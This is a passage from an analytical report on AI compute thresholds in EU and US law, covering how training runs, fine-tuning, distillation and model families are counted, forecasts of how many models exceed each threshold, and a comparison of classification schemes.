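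Political scientists often work with districts, counties and regions, so the MAUP could affect much of their research. Lee and colleagues checked every article in the *American Political Science Review* from 2016 to 2020. Of 221 articles with empirical analysis, 124 used data for spatial units, and in 53 of those the researchers could plausibly have chosen a different unit. In the *American Journal of Political Science*, the same was true of 59 out of 114. Few of the 53 articles in the first journal addressed the problem.

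The choice of unit can change a study's findings. One study used small statistical regions and explained support for Brexit by immigration and economic hardship, which it measured by exposure to imports. Lee and colleagues repeated the analysis with the next larger regions, which other researchers also use. In some models, hardship no longer had a significant association with the Leave vote, and areas with more immigrant arrivals were significantly *less* likely to support leaving.

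Another example is weaker than it looks. Lee and colleagues report that the correlation between population density and the Democratic vote ranges from almost perfectly negative across Idaho's congressional districts to almost perfectly positive across Minnesota's and Louisiana's. But Idaho has only two districts, and two points always lie on a straight line, so its correlation was almost bound to be extreme.

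A common defence is to repeat an analysis with a second set of units and show that the result holds. When Lee and colleagues tested this defence on simulated data, nearly a third of the pairs of unit systems in one set of comparisons gave inconsistent results, and more than a tenth did even in the best set. The check is still informative when only a few units are plausible, because a researcher can then try most of them.

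They recommend justifying the choice of unit before testing any alternatives. If a theory holds that city governments affect the murder rate, the right unit is the area a city government controls, and results for other units are irrelevant. They also reject the idea that smaller units are always safer, because an analysis below the level at which a cause operates can find an effect where there is none.

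### Moving a cut-point is not changing a unit

Suppose a legislature raises a threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP. A model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP leaves the regulated class, although its training compute has not changed. Similarly, if the cut-point in the town with four neighbourhoods moves from 12 to 15 percent, the south-west neighbourhood is no longer in the high class, but its unemployment rate is still 14 percent.

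In the MAUP, the cut-point stays fixed and the values change because the units being measured change. After the town merges its neighbourhoods into a western and an eastern area, no area has a rate of 14 or 16 percent. Openshaw and Alvanides note that, in spatial data generally, aggregation changes the objects available for study as well as the numbers.

So a compute threshold is not in itself a case of the MAUP, and neither is a dispute about whether it should be 10²⁵ or 10²⁶. That dispute belongs with the research on class breaks. Openshaw and Taylor's Iowa experiment doesn't show that compute thresholds are arbitrary, because it used no cut-points.

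Map-makers often have no say over their units. *Bivariate Construction of Equal-Class Thematic Maps*, an account of computer mapping, points out that the data usually come with their zones already fixed. Regulators of AI do have a say, because the operations performed in a data centre don't come already divided by model. Somebody has to decide which operations belong to one model before their total can be compared with the threshold.

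### One base run and its later training

Most large models go through at least two stages of training. In pre-training, the developer trains the model on a very large, general dataset. In later training, which includes fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the same parameters to make the model better at conversation, reasoning or a particular kind of work.

A hypothetical developer uses 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP for pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ for later training. If each run is counted separately, both are below the EU threshold of 10²⁵. If the two runs are counted as one model, the total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. This is the closest that compute thresholds come to the scale effect, because merging small units into a larger one changes the value, and therefore the class, even though the computation is the same.

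The EU has chosen the larger unit. The AI Act counts a model's *cumulative* training compute, and the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain what the Commission means by "model". A model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run, and any further development by the same company, or on its behalf, belongs to the same model, even after release. The invented developer therefore has one model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and regulators presume that it poses systemic risk. The Commission will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they don't bind companies and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

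This choice also affects when a model crosses the threshold. The Commission expects developers to estimate the cumulative total before pre-training begins. Developers whose estimate is above the threshold have two weeks to notify the Commission, while the rest have to keep tracking their compute for as long as the model is in use. A model released at 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could become a systemic-risk model a year later, after 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of updates, even if no single run looked unusual.

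California counts compute similarly. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, signed in September 2025, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification that a developer applies to an earlier model. If every figure were ten times larger, the invented model would cross California's threshold too.

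Heim and Koessler advise leaving out the compute for improvements made after the main run, which would keep the invented model at 8 × 10²⁴ and below the threshold. One reason to include that compute is that all of the training shaped the parameters. Another is that a developer could otherwise stay below the threshold by calling part of its training something else. But a sum counts every operation equally, although an operation in later training may add much more or much less capability than one in pre-training. This is an objection to compute as a measure, so it would apply to a single run as well.

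### When another company does the later training

Many companies build on models they did not train. If every small adjustment created a new regulated model, thousands of businesses would take on duties meant for the largest developers. The European Commission therefore treats a modifier as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third as much training compute as the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* repeats this threshold and adds that a modifier who crosses it has to document only the changes and the new training data.

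The same later training can therefore have different consequences depending on who does it. The table starts from a base run of 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a third of which is about 2.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

| Later training | By the original developer | By another company |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10²⁴ | Total 9.5 × 10²⁴, below the threshold | 19% of the base run, no new provider |
| 2.5 × 10²⁴ | Total 1.05 × 10²⁵, above the threshold | 31% of the base run, no new provider |
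| 3 × 10²⁴ | Total 1.1 × 10²⁵, above the threshold | 38% of the base run, the company becomes a provider |

In the middle row, the two models could have identical finished parameters, yet only one is subject to systemic-risk duties. That seems odd if the count is meant to find dangerous models. It makes more sense as a way to decide who is responsible, since the Commission argues that the original developer can't reasonably foresee how such a large modification will affect the risks.

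The bottom row is less settled than it looks. The Commission's guidance on modifiers and systemic risk covers cases where the original model is already in the systemic-risk class, and the modified model then joins the class automatically. Here the original is below the threshold, and the modified model's class depends on whether the base run counts towards its cumulative compute. If it does, the total is again 1.1 × 10²⁵.

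The Commission made the threshold relative because training on a given amount of data takes more compute when the model has more parameters. Modifying a model with the same dataset might take ten times as much compute if the model is ten times the size, so a fixed threshold could cover the modification of the large model but not the small one. The drawback is that the more compute the original model took to train, the more another company can add before it becomes a provider. For GPT-4.5, that is about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, a third of the model's estimated total and about twice the amount that triggers the presumption of systemic risk for a new model.

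Modifications can also accumulate. If three companies in turn each add 2.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the invented base model, the final model's training compute totals 1.52 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but no company has added a third of the base model's compute. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the one-third criterion and describes it as mainly forward-looking.

Many developers don't publish how much compute they used, so a modifier may not know the figure for the original model. If the modifier can't estimate it either, the Commission sets the limit at one third of a legal threshold instead. That threshold is 10²⁵ for an original in the systemic-risk class and 10²³ for any other general-purpose model, the level above which the Commission generally considers a language model to be general-purpose. For the base model of 8 × 10²⁴, a modifier who couldn't find or estimate the original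 compute would have a limit of 3.3 × 10²² instead of 2.7 × 10²⁴, which is about eighty times lower.

California, by contrast, places its main duties on "frontier developers", which must themselves have used, or intend to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. On its face, this definition allows a company to turn somebody else's model into a frontier model by training it further, without becoming a frontier developer.

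### Synthetic data, copies and model families

Developers increasingly train models on synthetic data, which is text or other material generated by an AI model. Suppose a developer trains model A with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, uses another 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to generate training material with A, and then trains model B on that material with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. If the compute used to generate the material is counted toward A, then A is above 10²⁵ FLOP and B is below. If it is counted toward B, then B is above and A is below. The number of models is the same either way, so this is a zoning effect, not a scale effect.

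According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the EU counts the compute used to generate synthetic data along with pre-training and fine-tuning. If model A generates data that is used to train model B, that compute counts toward B. This seems right, since generating the data does not change A.

Smaller copies of a model raise a similar question. In distillation, a developer trains a small model to imitate a large one. In quantisation, the developer stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it takes less computing power to run. Neither needs much compute compared with the original training, so a copy judged on its own would almost always fall below the threshold, even if it kept most of the original's abilities. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a post on the law blog Technology's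 Legal Edge, reports that the count for such a copy includes the original model's compute. If the original took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train and the distilled model took another 10²⁴, the distilled model's total would be 2.1 × 10²⁵, which exceeds the threshold.

Counting the teacher's training compute toward a heavily distilled model probably overstates what the model can do, since a very small student can't reproduce all of its teacher's abilities. But counting only the student's own compute understates it, possibly by more. New York's legislature tried a compromise in the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, before later amendments, which classed a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model if the distillation used more than $5 million worth of compute.

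A family of models is harder still to count, because its members share part of their training. Suppose a developer uses its 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP base model to make one version for programmers and another for conversation, each with 1.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of later training. Each version has had 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP in total, which is below the threshold, but the family as a whole has had 1.1 × 10²⁵, which is above it. Under a literal reading of the Commission's account of the lifecycle, all of the company's later development belongs to the same model. That reading favours the larger figure, even though no version that anyone can use has had more than 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training.

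Developers can also merge models by combining their parameters, which takes very little compute. If two models share a base trained with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and each receives another 10²⁴ FLOP of training, adding their totals gives 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That sum counts the base run twice, and the training runs used only 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission names merging, distillation and quantisation as techniques that make it hard to say where a model begins and ends.

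Researchers who track the industry face the same question. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts a model only if it involves a new training run above the threshold, and doesn't count later training separately. The Chinese company DeepSeek made its reasoning model, R1, by further training its general model, V3, so Epoch AI counts the two as one model. It uses this rule because there may be a great many such variants and they are difficult to track, but it acknowledges that some could be significant in their own right.

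Epoch AI warns that its definition may be narrower than that of a policy framework that counts each released variant. On V3 and R1, however, it appears to agree with the Commission, because the same company did the later training. If another company had made R1 with more than a third of V3's compute, the Commission would count a second model with a second provider, while Epoch AI would still count one model. The choice of definition can change any tally of models above a threshold. For example, a base model at 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP with five released variants adds one to Epoch AI's count and five to a count of variants.

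### Where the likeness ends

Merging areas averages their rates, whereas merging training runs adds up their compute. When the town joined its neighbourhoods, the new rates always fell between the old ones, and whether a district ended up above 12 percent depended on which neighbourhoods it contained. Including another run can only raise a compute total, so a regulator knows in advance that a broader definition of "model" will raise each model's figure. Geographers can rarely predict which way merging areas will move a result, and this is much of what makes the MAUP troublesome.

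Training runs also have no location. *Multivariate Regionalization* distinguishes a region from a class by requiring the members of a region to be contiguous. In Iowa, this requirement somewhat limits the possible results. The correlation ranged from −0.363 to 0.990 for contiguous zones, and from −0.594 to 0.985 when the 2026 re-run sorted counties into six groups regardless of position. The closest equivalent to contiguity among AI models is descent. It makes sense to add V3's compute to R1's because R1 was built on V3, but not to add the compute of two unrelated models from different companies.

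Descent rules out most combinations of training runs, so there are far fewer ways to define a model than to divide a state. Ignoring contiguity, there are about 10⁷⁴ ways to sort 99 counties into six groups. For the base model with two versions, there are perhaps four reasonable units: the single run, the version with its full history, the family, and everything the company trains, which is close to the unit that Ball and Ramakrishnan favour. With so few, a regulator can calculate the total compute under each and check whether the model's class changes.

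Each Iowa county belongs to exactly one zone, so the zones add up to the state, but the compute totals of AI models can overlap. A base run's compute counts toward every model built from it, so a run with 50 descendants is counted in 50 totals. This doesn't affect whether any one model is above a threshold, but adding up the totals would badly overstate how much compute the industry had used.

The largest difference is that a compute threshold usually involves no correlation. Openshaw and Taylor's results came from correlating two variables, whereas a regulator compares one number with another. The Iowa figures therefore cannot show how often a compute total will be misleading. Something close to the full MAUP would arise if a researcher correlated training compute with test scores across many models. The researcher could count V3 and R1 as one point or two, and could include or exclude V3's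 compute in R1's total. Each choice might change the estimated relationship.

### Choosing the unit by its purpose

Lee and colleagues' advice to justify the unit before testing alternatives applies to AI compute better than the Iowa statistics do. Local labour markets are a good precedent from geography, and Openshaw and Alvanides cite them as the best example of zones designed for a purpose. Their boundaries are still partly arbitrary, but they are meaningful for studying jobs, and nobody claims they suit the study of disease.

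The right unit for a compute threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. If the purpose is to find models that may be dangerous, capability matters most. People can misuse only a model that exists, and its abilities come from all the training that shaped its parameters, whoever paid for it. This favours counting each released version with its full training history and leaving out sibling versions, which contributed nothing to it. It is also a reason not to treat each run as a separate unit, since the 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP of later training in the invented example did not produce a model on its own. If the purpose is to decide which company must test a model and report on it, there is more reason to consider who did the training, as the one-third rule does. The EU uses training compute for both purposes, which may be why its treatment of modified models looks inconsistent when judged against either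 one.

A regulator can still follow the advice to repeat the count with other plausible units. A model with a base run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP is above the EU threshold of 10²⁵ whether or not the count includes later training, synthetic data and sibling versions. The invented model, with 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP of pre-training and 3 × 10²⁴ of later training, is above the threshold under some definitions and below it under others, so a regulator classifying it has to justify the choice of unit as well as the threshold.

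## How many AI models does each compute threshold capture?

Once a regulator has decided what counts as one model, the threshold determines how many models carry extra duties. That number can change quickly even if the threshold doesn't. According to Epoch AI, developers trained only two models with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020 but released over 40 in 2023. By May 2025, at least 324 models were probably above that threshold, according to Epoch AI's forecast of model counts.

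### The thresholds in law

Governments have mostly used three numbers. The EU uses 10²³ and 10²⁵ FLOP, and American rules use 10²⁶.

| Threshold | Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it triggers | Can a developer rebut it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | European Commission guidelines | In use | Duties for general-purpose models, such as technical documentation and a copyright policy | In effect, because the figure is only indicative |
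| 10²⁵ | EU AI Act | In force | Notification, model evaluation, risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity | Yes |
| 10²⁶ | California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) | In force since January 2026 | A public report at release and incident reporting, plus a published safety framework for large developers | No |
| 10²⁶ | New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | A published safety framework and incident reporting for large developers | No |
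| 10²⁶ | US Executive Order 14110 | Revoked in January 2025 | Reports to the federal government on training and safety tests | No |
| 10²⁶ | US AI Diffusion Framework | Withdrawn in May 2025 | Export licences for the parameters of closed models | No |

Article 51 of the EU's AI Act presumes, subject to rebuttal, that a model above the 10²⁵ line has "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the systemic-risk class. To keep such a model out of the class, the developer has to argue, when it notifies the Commission under Article 52, that the model poses no systemic risk despite its compute. The Commission decides whether to accept the argument. It can also place a model below the line in the class, based on factors such as the model's abilities and number of users.

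The 10²³ figure is an even looser cut-off. The Commission's guidelines combine it with a test of whether the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that meets both criteria is still not general-purpose if it can do only one narrow task, such as transcribing speech, and a model trained with less compute can be general-purpose if its abilities are broad enough.

California's threshold works differently because it is part of a definition. A model above 10²⁶ operations is a "frontier model" whether or not it is dangerous, and the developer has no procedure for contesting that classification. The law also has a revenue cut-point. Developers that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must publish a safety framework and follow it, while smaller developers have lighter duties. New York's legislature originally combined 10²⁶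 operations with a compute cost of more than $100 million, but later amendments brought the act close to California's, including the $500 million revenue test.

By early December 2026, members of Congress had also put forward three major proposals on frontier AI: Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's thresholds could still apply if one passed.

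The two withdrawn federal rules were both short-lived. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked fifteen months later, also set a lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The Diffusion Framework, an export rule from January 2025, lasted four months. Few or no models released while the rules were in force had used 10²⁶ FLOP, so almost all the models they were meant to cover came later.

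### How many models are above each line

In its most recent full count, which runs to mid-2025, Epoch AI identified 33 publicly disclosed models above 10²⁵ FLOP and another 22 that were probably below that threshold but could have been above it. According to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Models*, about two models above 10²⁵ FLOP were released each month in 2024.

The 33 models came from twelve developers. OpenAI made eight, Google six and Anthropic five, together more than half. Having fewer developers reduces a regulator's workload, because reading one company's safety procedures takes much less effort than reading eight companies'.

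Epoch AI gave numerical estimates for 25 of the 33 models, and only xAI's Grok 3 and, more speculatively, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 were above 10²⁶. A later Epoch AI table, with models up to June 2026, raises the estimate for GPT-4.5 from 6.4 × 10²⁵ to 3.8 × 10²⁶, which moves it from between the EU and Californian thresholds to above both. The same table puts Grok 3 at 3.5 × 10²⁶ and Grok 4 at 5.0 × 10²⁶, and has no estimate for Claude Opus 4.

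Published estimates therefore put three or four models above California's threshold, but the true number is almost certainly higher, because the table has no compute figure for Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, which were among the strongest models in the first half of 2026. Developers have published fewer training details in recent years, so compute is often hardest to estimate for the models most likely to exceed a high threshold.

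### Why the same move can reclassify nine models or none

Moving a threshold changes the class of every model between the old position and the new one, and of no others. If *N*(*c*) is the number of models with at least *c* FLOP, raising the line from *c*₁ to *c*₂ removes

N(c₁) − N(c₂)

models from the regulated class. How far the line moves matters less than how many models are in its path.

Epoch AI's mid-2025 list gives numerical compute estimates for 25 models. Doubling the threshold from 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁵ removes nine of them, including Pangu Ultra, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Doubling it from 7 × 10²⁵ to 1.4 × 10²⁶ removes none, so a law could set its threshold anywhere in that range and cover the same listed models.

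Raising the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ removes 23 of the 25 models, even though it looks like a single step when people write thresholds as powers of ten. Coverage falls from most large developers to two models.

A threshold set near the largest training runs usually has few models near it at first, so a small error in placing it affects few models. As more developers reach that amount of compute, more models fall close to the threshold. Moving it then changes how many more models are classified, and more companies have a reason to lobby about it.

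### Two forecasts of the count

Two groups published forecasts in spring 2025 of how many models the fixed thresholds would capture. Kumar and Manning (April 2025) started with the total compute available for AI. They assumed about 40 percent of it would go to training, divided that share among models of different sizes based on the pattern of past releases, and counted the models above each threshold. They repeated this with many combinations of assumptions to produce a median and a range of outcomes.

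For its May 2025 forecast, Epoch AI first projected the compute used in the largest training run by multiplying together spending on the largest computing cluster, the computing power each dollar buys, and the length of the run. If past trends continue, the largest run would grow about 4.6-fold a year, and its cluster would cost $200 billion by 2030. Epoch AI then projected that the number of notable models released each year would grow by 18 percent annually. It assigned each model an amount of compute relative to the largest run, based on the pattern from 2010 to 2024.

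Its two alternative scenarios assume different levels of investment and competition. In the conservative one, investment stalls, the largest cluster costs $30 billion, and three models a year use at least a tenth of the compute of the largest training run. In the aggressive one, the largest cluster costs $1 trillion and more than 50 models a year reach that level.

| Forecast | Threshold | Date | Low | Central | High |
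|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁵ | End of 2028 | 103 | 165 | 306 |
| Kumar and Manning | 10²⁶ | End of 2028 | 45 | 81 | 148 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | Start of 2027 | About 10 | About 30 | About 80 |
| Epoch AI | 10²⁶ | 2030 | 61 | 235 | 528 |

Kumar and Manning's low and high figures are the ends of a 90 percent range, so they expected the true count to fall outside it about one time in ten. Epoch AI's low and high figures come from its conservative and aggressive scenarios, which it calls plausible extremes but gives no probabilities for.

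The forecasts also use different dates, which makes them look further apart than they are. Epoch AI's central projection reaches 80 models above 10²⁶ by 2028, roughly a year before Kumar and Manning's median reaches 81 at the end of 2028. But the count grows so fast that a year makes a large difference. Interpolating between Epoch AI's figures for 2028 and 2030 gives around 150 models by the end of 2028, nearly twice Kumar and Manning's median and about the top of their range.

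Epoch AI forecasts more models above 10²⁶ than Kumar and Manning do, but fewer near the frontier. Kumar and Manning expected 14 to 16 models a year within one order of magnitude of the largest run, while Epoch AI's central scenario has 11 in 2030 and fewer before that. Epoch AI's extra models above 10²⁶ must therefore be more than an order of magnitude below the largest run. Their number depends on how quickly the largest run grows beyond 10²⁶ and how compute is spread among the smaller runs.

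The spread alone could explain the gap. Epoch AI found that swapping the pattern of one unusual year for another's (2010 and 2017) could change its predicted counts by up to a factor of two. After making its predictions, Epoch AI also checked whether the world could supply enough electricity for all the training runs. An early version failed this check, so Epoch AI cut the largest cluster in the central scenario from about $300 billion to $200 billion. Kumar and Manning didn't need this correction because they divided up a fixed total from the start.

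Their weak point is that total, which may be too large. Epoch AI's *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* used documents from the stock market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. Both had spent most of their research compute on experiments and other work besides the final training runs of the models they released. If that is typical, 40 percent of all AI compute is probably too high a share for the runs that produce released models, and a lower share would tend to reduce the forecast. However, the evidence covers only two companies, both smaller than the American leaders.

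Both forecasts relied on Epoch AI's database of notable models, so they are not independent and share its gaps. The database omits, among others, undisclosed models and models too obscure to count as notable. The second gap grows as a threshold falls behind the frontier. Of the 324 or more models above 10²³ FLOP in May 2025, only 156 were notable, so a count of notable models would have missed at least half of those the Commission's guidelines might cover.

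### How the forecasts compare with the count

For the EU threshold, the available count fits Kumar and Manning's forecast fairly well. Going from 33 models in mid-2025 to their median of 165 at the end of 2028 would take about 38 new models a year. At the 2024 pace of about 24 a year, the total would reach 117, which is inside their range but towards the low end. They expected releases to speed up, as the median requires, because each year more companies can reach a fixed amount of compute.

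The 10²⁶ forecast is harder to judge. Epoch AI expected about 10 notable models above that threshold by the start of 2026 and about 30 by the start of 2027, or about 10 by the start of 2027 even in its conservative scenario. Published estimates place three or four models above the threshold.

Missing estimates probably explain much of the shortfall, but developers may also have trained smaller models than the trend suggested. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about a sixth of the compute used for GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 is newer and scores higher on Epoch's capabilities index. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that the big companies invested heavily in making training more efficient and ran many experiments before each costly run. Grok 4 had the largest known pre-training run, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than smaller models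 such as GPT-5.

The largest known training run in Epoch AI's data is still Grok 4, released in July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, somebody should have trained a model with about 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by July 2026. Either somebody did so without disclosing enough for an estimate, or growth slowed. If there are large undisclosed runs, California's law covers more models than outsiders can count. If growth slowed, some of the most capable models could fall below 10²⁶ FLOP and outside the law's definition of a frontier model, as GPT-5 would on Epoch AI's estimate. OpenAI would still be a frontier developer because of GPT-4.5, but the report that California requires for each new frontier model wouldn't apply to GPT-5.

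### Thresholds that move with the frontier

Epoch AI concluded that regulators using a fixed threshold will have to either hire more staff or raise the threshold. A frontier-relative threshold avoids this problem because it rises automatically as the largest training runs grow. The usual proposal is to set it at one tenth of the largest training run to date, and Kumar and Manning's figure of 14 to 16 models a year uses this definition. Grok 4, the largest run so far, used 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the threshold would now be 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

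The reason the count stays steady can be put in a formula. Let *M* be the compute of the largest run, *N* the number of models released in a year, and *F*(*s*) the share of them that use at least a fraction *s* of *M*. The two kinds of threshold then capture these numbers of new models each year:

Fixed threshold at *c*: N × F(c / M)

Threshold at one tenth of the frontier: N × F(0.1)

Suppose the fixed threshold *c* is 10²⁶ FLOP and the largest training run *M* is 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The threshold is then a fifth of *M*, so it captures only the very largest runs. If *M* grows fivefold a year, the threshold falls to 1/25 of *M* after one year and 1/125 after two. *F*, the share of models captured, rises each year because far more models are within a factor of 125 of the largest run than within a factor of five. A frontier-relative threshold stays at a tenth of *M*, so the number of models it captures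 grows only if more models are released or more developers keep up with the largest run.

Neither of those is guaranteed to stay constant. Epoch AI found a historical median of three notable models a year within a factor of ten of the largest training run, and its scenarios for 2030 have 3, 11 and 56. Kumar and Manning's "steady" figure is much less certain than a range of 14 to 16 suggests, because that range covers only their median forecasts for different years and leaves out the uncertainty within each year. A frontier-relative threshold stops rising compute from increasing the number of models captured, but a regulator could still face 56 a year if competition became intense.

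Legislators would also have to choose how to define the frontier. One version of Epoch AI's database page defines frontier models as those in the top ten by training compute at release, and another, apparently later, version uses the top five. A rank-based rule, like one based on quantiles, limits how many models can be in the class at the start, but not how far their compute can fall below the leader's. The fifth-largest model could have half the leader's compute or a hundredth of it.

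A moving threshold also stops covering older models as larger ones appear. GPT-4 took about 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, which was close to the largest run in the world when OpenAI released it in March 2023. Its training compute is still above the EU's fixed threshold but is now less than half the frontier-relative one. Dropping older models makes sense if the purpose is to monitor the newest and least understood systems, but less sense if models trained with a given amount of compute remain as dangerous as they were.

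None of the laws in force adjusts its threshold automatically. The AI Act lets the Commission amend the 10²⁵ figure as technology changes. Starting in 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the definitions every year, but they take effect only if the legislature adopts them. These procedures allow someone to consider whether a change is wise, but they also slow it down.

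### Twelve models under six schemes

The table below shows the effect of these choices on one model from each of twelve developers, using Epoch AI's compute estimates. Many recent flagships have no estimate, so these are not the twelve strongest models. The table includes GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which have since had several successors. Google's entry is Gemma 3, a small model with openly available parameters, because Gemini 3.1 Pro has no estimate.

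Four of the schemes sort the models into three classes using methods from mapmaking: equal intervals on raw compute, equal intervals on the logarithm of compute, quantiles, and natural breaks on the logarithm of compute. The fifth uses the legal thresholds of 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP. The sixth uses the frontier-relative line at 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP and creates only two classes.

| Model | Compute (FLOP) | Equal intervals, raw | Equal intervals, log | Quantiles | Natural breaks, log | Legal lines | One tenth of frontier |
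|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | High | High | High | High | High | Above |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | Low | High | High | Middle | Middle | Above |
| Llama 3.1-405B (Meta) | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Low | Middle | High | Middle | Middle | Below |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | Low | Middle | High | Middle | Middle | Below |
| Mistral Large 2 (Mistral) | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | Low | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle | Below |
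| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | 1.5 × 10²⁵ | Low | Middle | Middle | Middle | Middle | Below |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (DeepSeek) | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | Low | Middle | Middle | Middle | Low | Below |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | 5.8 × 10²⁴ | Low | Low | Middle | Low | Low | Below |
| GLM-4.7 (Z.ai) | 4.4 × 10²⁴ | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Below |
| DBRX (Databricks) | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Below |
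| Gemma 3 27B (Google) | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Below |
| Phi-4 (Microsoft) | 9.3 × 10²³ | Low | Low | Low | Low | Low | Below |

Seven of the twelve models change class depending on which of the five three-class schemes is used. Three of them, GPT-5, Llama 3.1-405B and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, each appear in all three classes. Grok 4 is always in the top class, and the four smallest models are always in the bottom one.

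Equal intervals on raw compute are nearly useless here. The cut-points fall at about 1.7 × 10²⁶ and 3.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so Grok 4 is the only model in the top class, the middle class is empty, and GPT-5 is in the same class as Phi-4 despite using about 70 times as much compute. Legislators who spaced thresholds evenly in FLOP would get a similar result.

On the logarithmic scale, the equal-interval cut-points are 7.6 × 10²⁴ and 6.1 × 10²⁵. The resulting classes differ from those produced by natural breaks only for GPT-5, which is just above the upper cut-point and therefore in the top class. Natural breaks put it in the middle class because its compute is much closer to Llama's than to Grok 4's.

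Quantiles produce the largest top class because they require it to contain four models. Llama and Claude 3.7 Sonnet join Grok 4, even though Grok 4 used at least 13 times as much compute as either. A regulator with the staff to examine exactly four models might still find this scheme useful, but a developer's model could move into or out of the top class because of what competitors released.

The legal thresholds classify every model except DeepSeek-V4-Pro the same way natural breaks do. Of the 55 ways to divide the twelve values into three classes, the legal grouping has the second-highest goodness of variance fit on the logarithmic scale, 0.86, just behind natural breaks at 0.87. Equal intervals score 0.84 and quantiles 0.79. The legal grouping's high score is partly luck, because the thresholds were chosen before most of these models existed, and a different twelve models could easily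 have produced a lower one.

DeepSeek-V4-Pro is the model whose class is most sensitive to the EU threshold. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3 percent below 10²⁵ FLOP, a difference far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate. Another 3 × 10²³ FLOP of training by DeepSeek would bring it to the threshold. The data also has no wide gap that would justify placing the break on one side of the model rather than the other. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has about 1.7 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, the next model below it, and Qwen3-Max, the next model above, has about 1.5 times the compute of DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Natural breaks put DeepSeek-V4-Pro with the larger models by a small margin, while the EU threshold puts it with the smaller ones.

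Under the EU rule, six of the twelve models are presumed to pose systemic risk. If the EU instead set its threshold at one tenth of the frontier, only Grok 4 and GPT-5 would be. The other four, Llama 3.1-405B, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Mistral Large 2 and Qwen3-Max, are above the EU line but below one tenth of the frontier. All twelve are above 10²³, so the Commission's lower line doesn't distinguish between them.

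The missing flagships could change some of these classes. If one of them took 2.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP to train, the amount expected after a year of fivefold growth from Grok 4, the frontier-relative line would rise to 2.5 × 10²⁶ and GPT-5 would fall below it. The equal-interval cut-points on the logarithmic scale would rise to about 1.3 × 10²⁵ and 1.8 × 10²⁶, moving GPT-5 from the high class to the middle and DeepSeek-V4-Pro from the middle to the low. All twelve models would keep their classes under the fixed legal lines.

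## Does a fixed amount of training compute keep marking the same level of danger?

The fixed compute thresholds in EU and American law keep a model in the same class whatever its competitors do. That stability is useful only if training with 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP still produces roughly the same abilities in later models. Developers keep learning to train more capable models with the same amount of compute, so the abilities of models above and below a fixed threshold can change over time.

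A threshold can misclassify models because its cut-point is in the wrong place or because its measure ranks the models in the wrong order. Moving the cut-point can fully correct only the first problem. Suppose four models took 1, 2, 4 and 8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and the threshold is 3 × 10²⁵. If the three largest are dangerous, the threshold misses one of them, and lowering it to 1.5 × 10²⁵ corrects the mistake. If only the models at 2 and 8 × 10²⁵ are dangerous, every possible threshold either misses a dangerous model or catches a harmless one, because the harmless model at 4 × 10²⁵ used more compute than the dangerous one at 2 × 10²⁵.

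### Compute as a first filter

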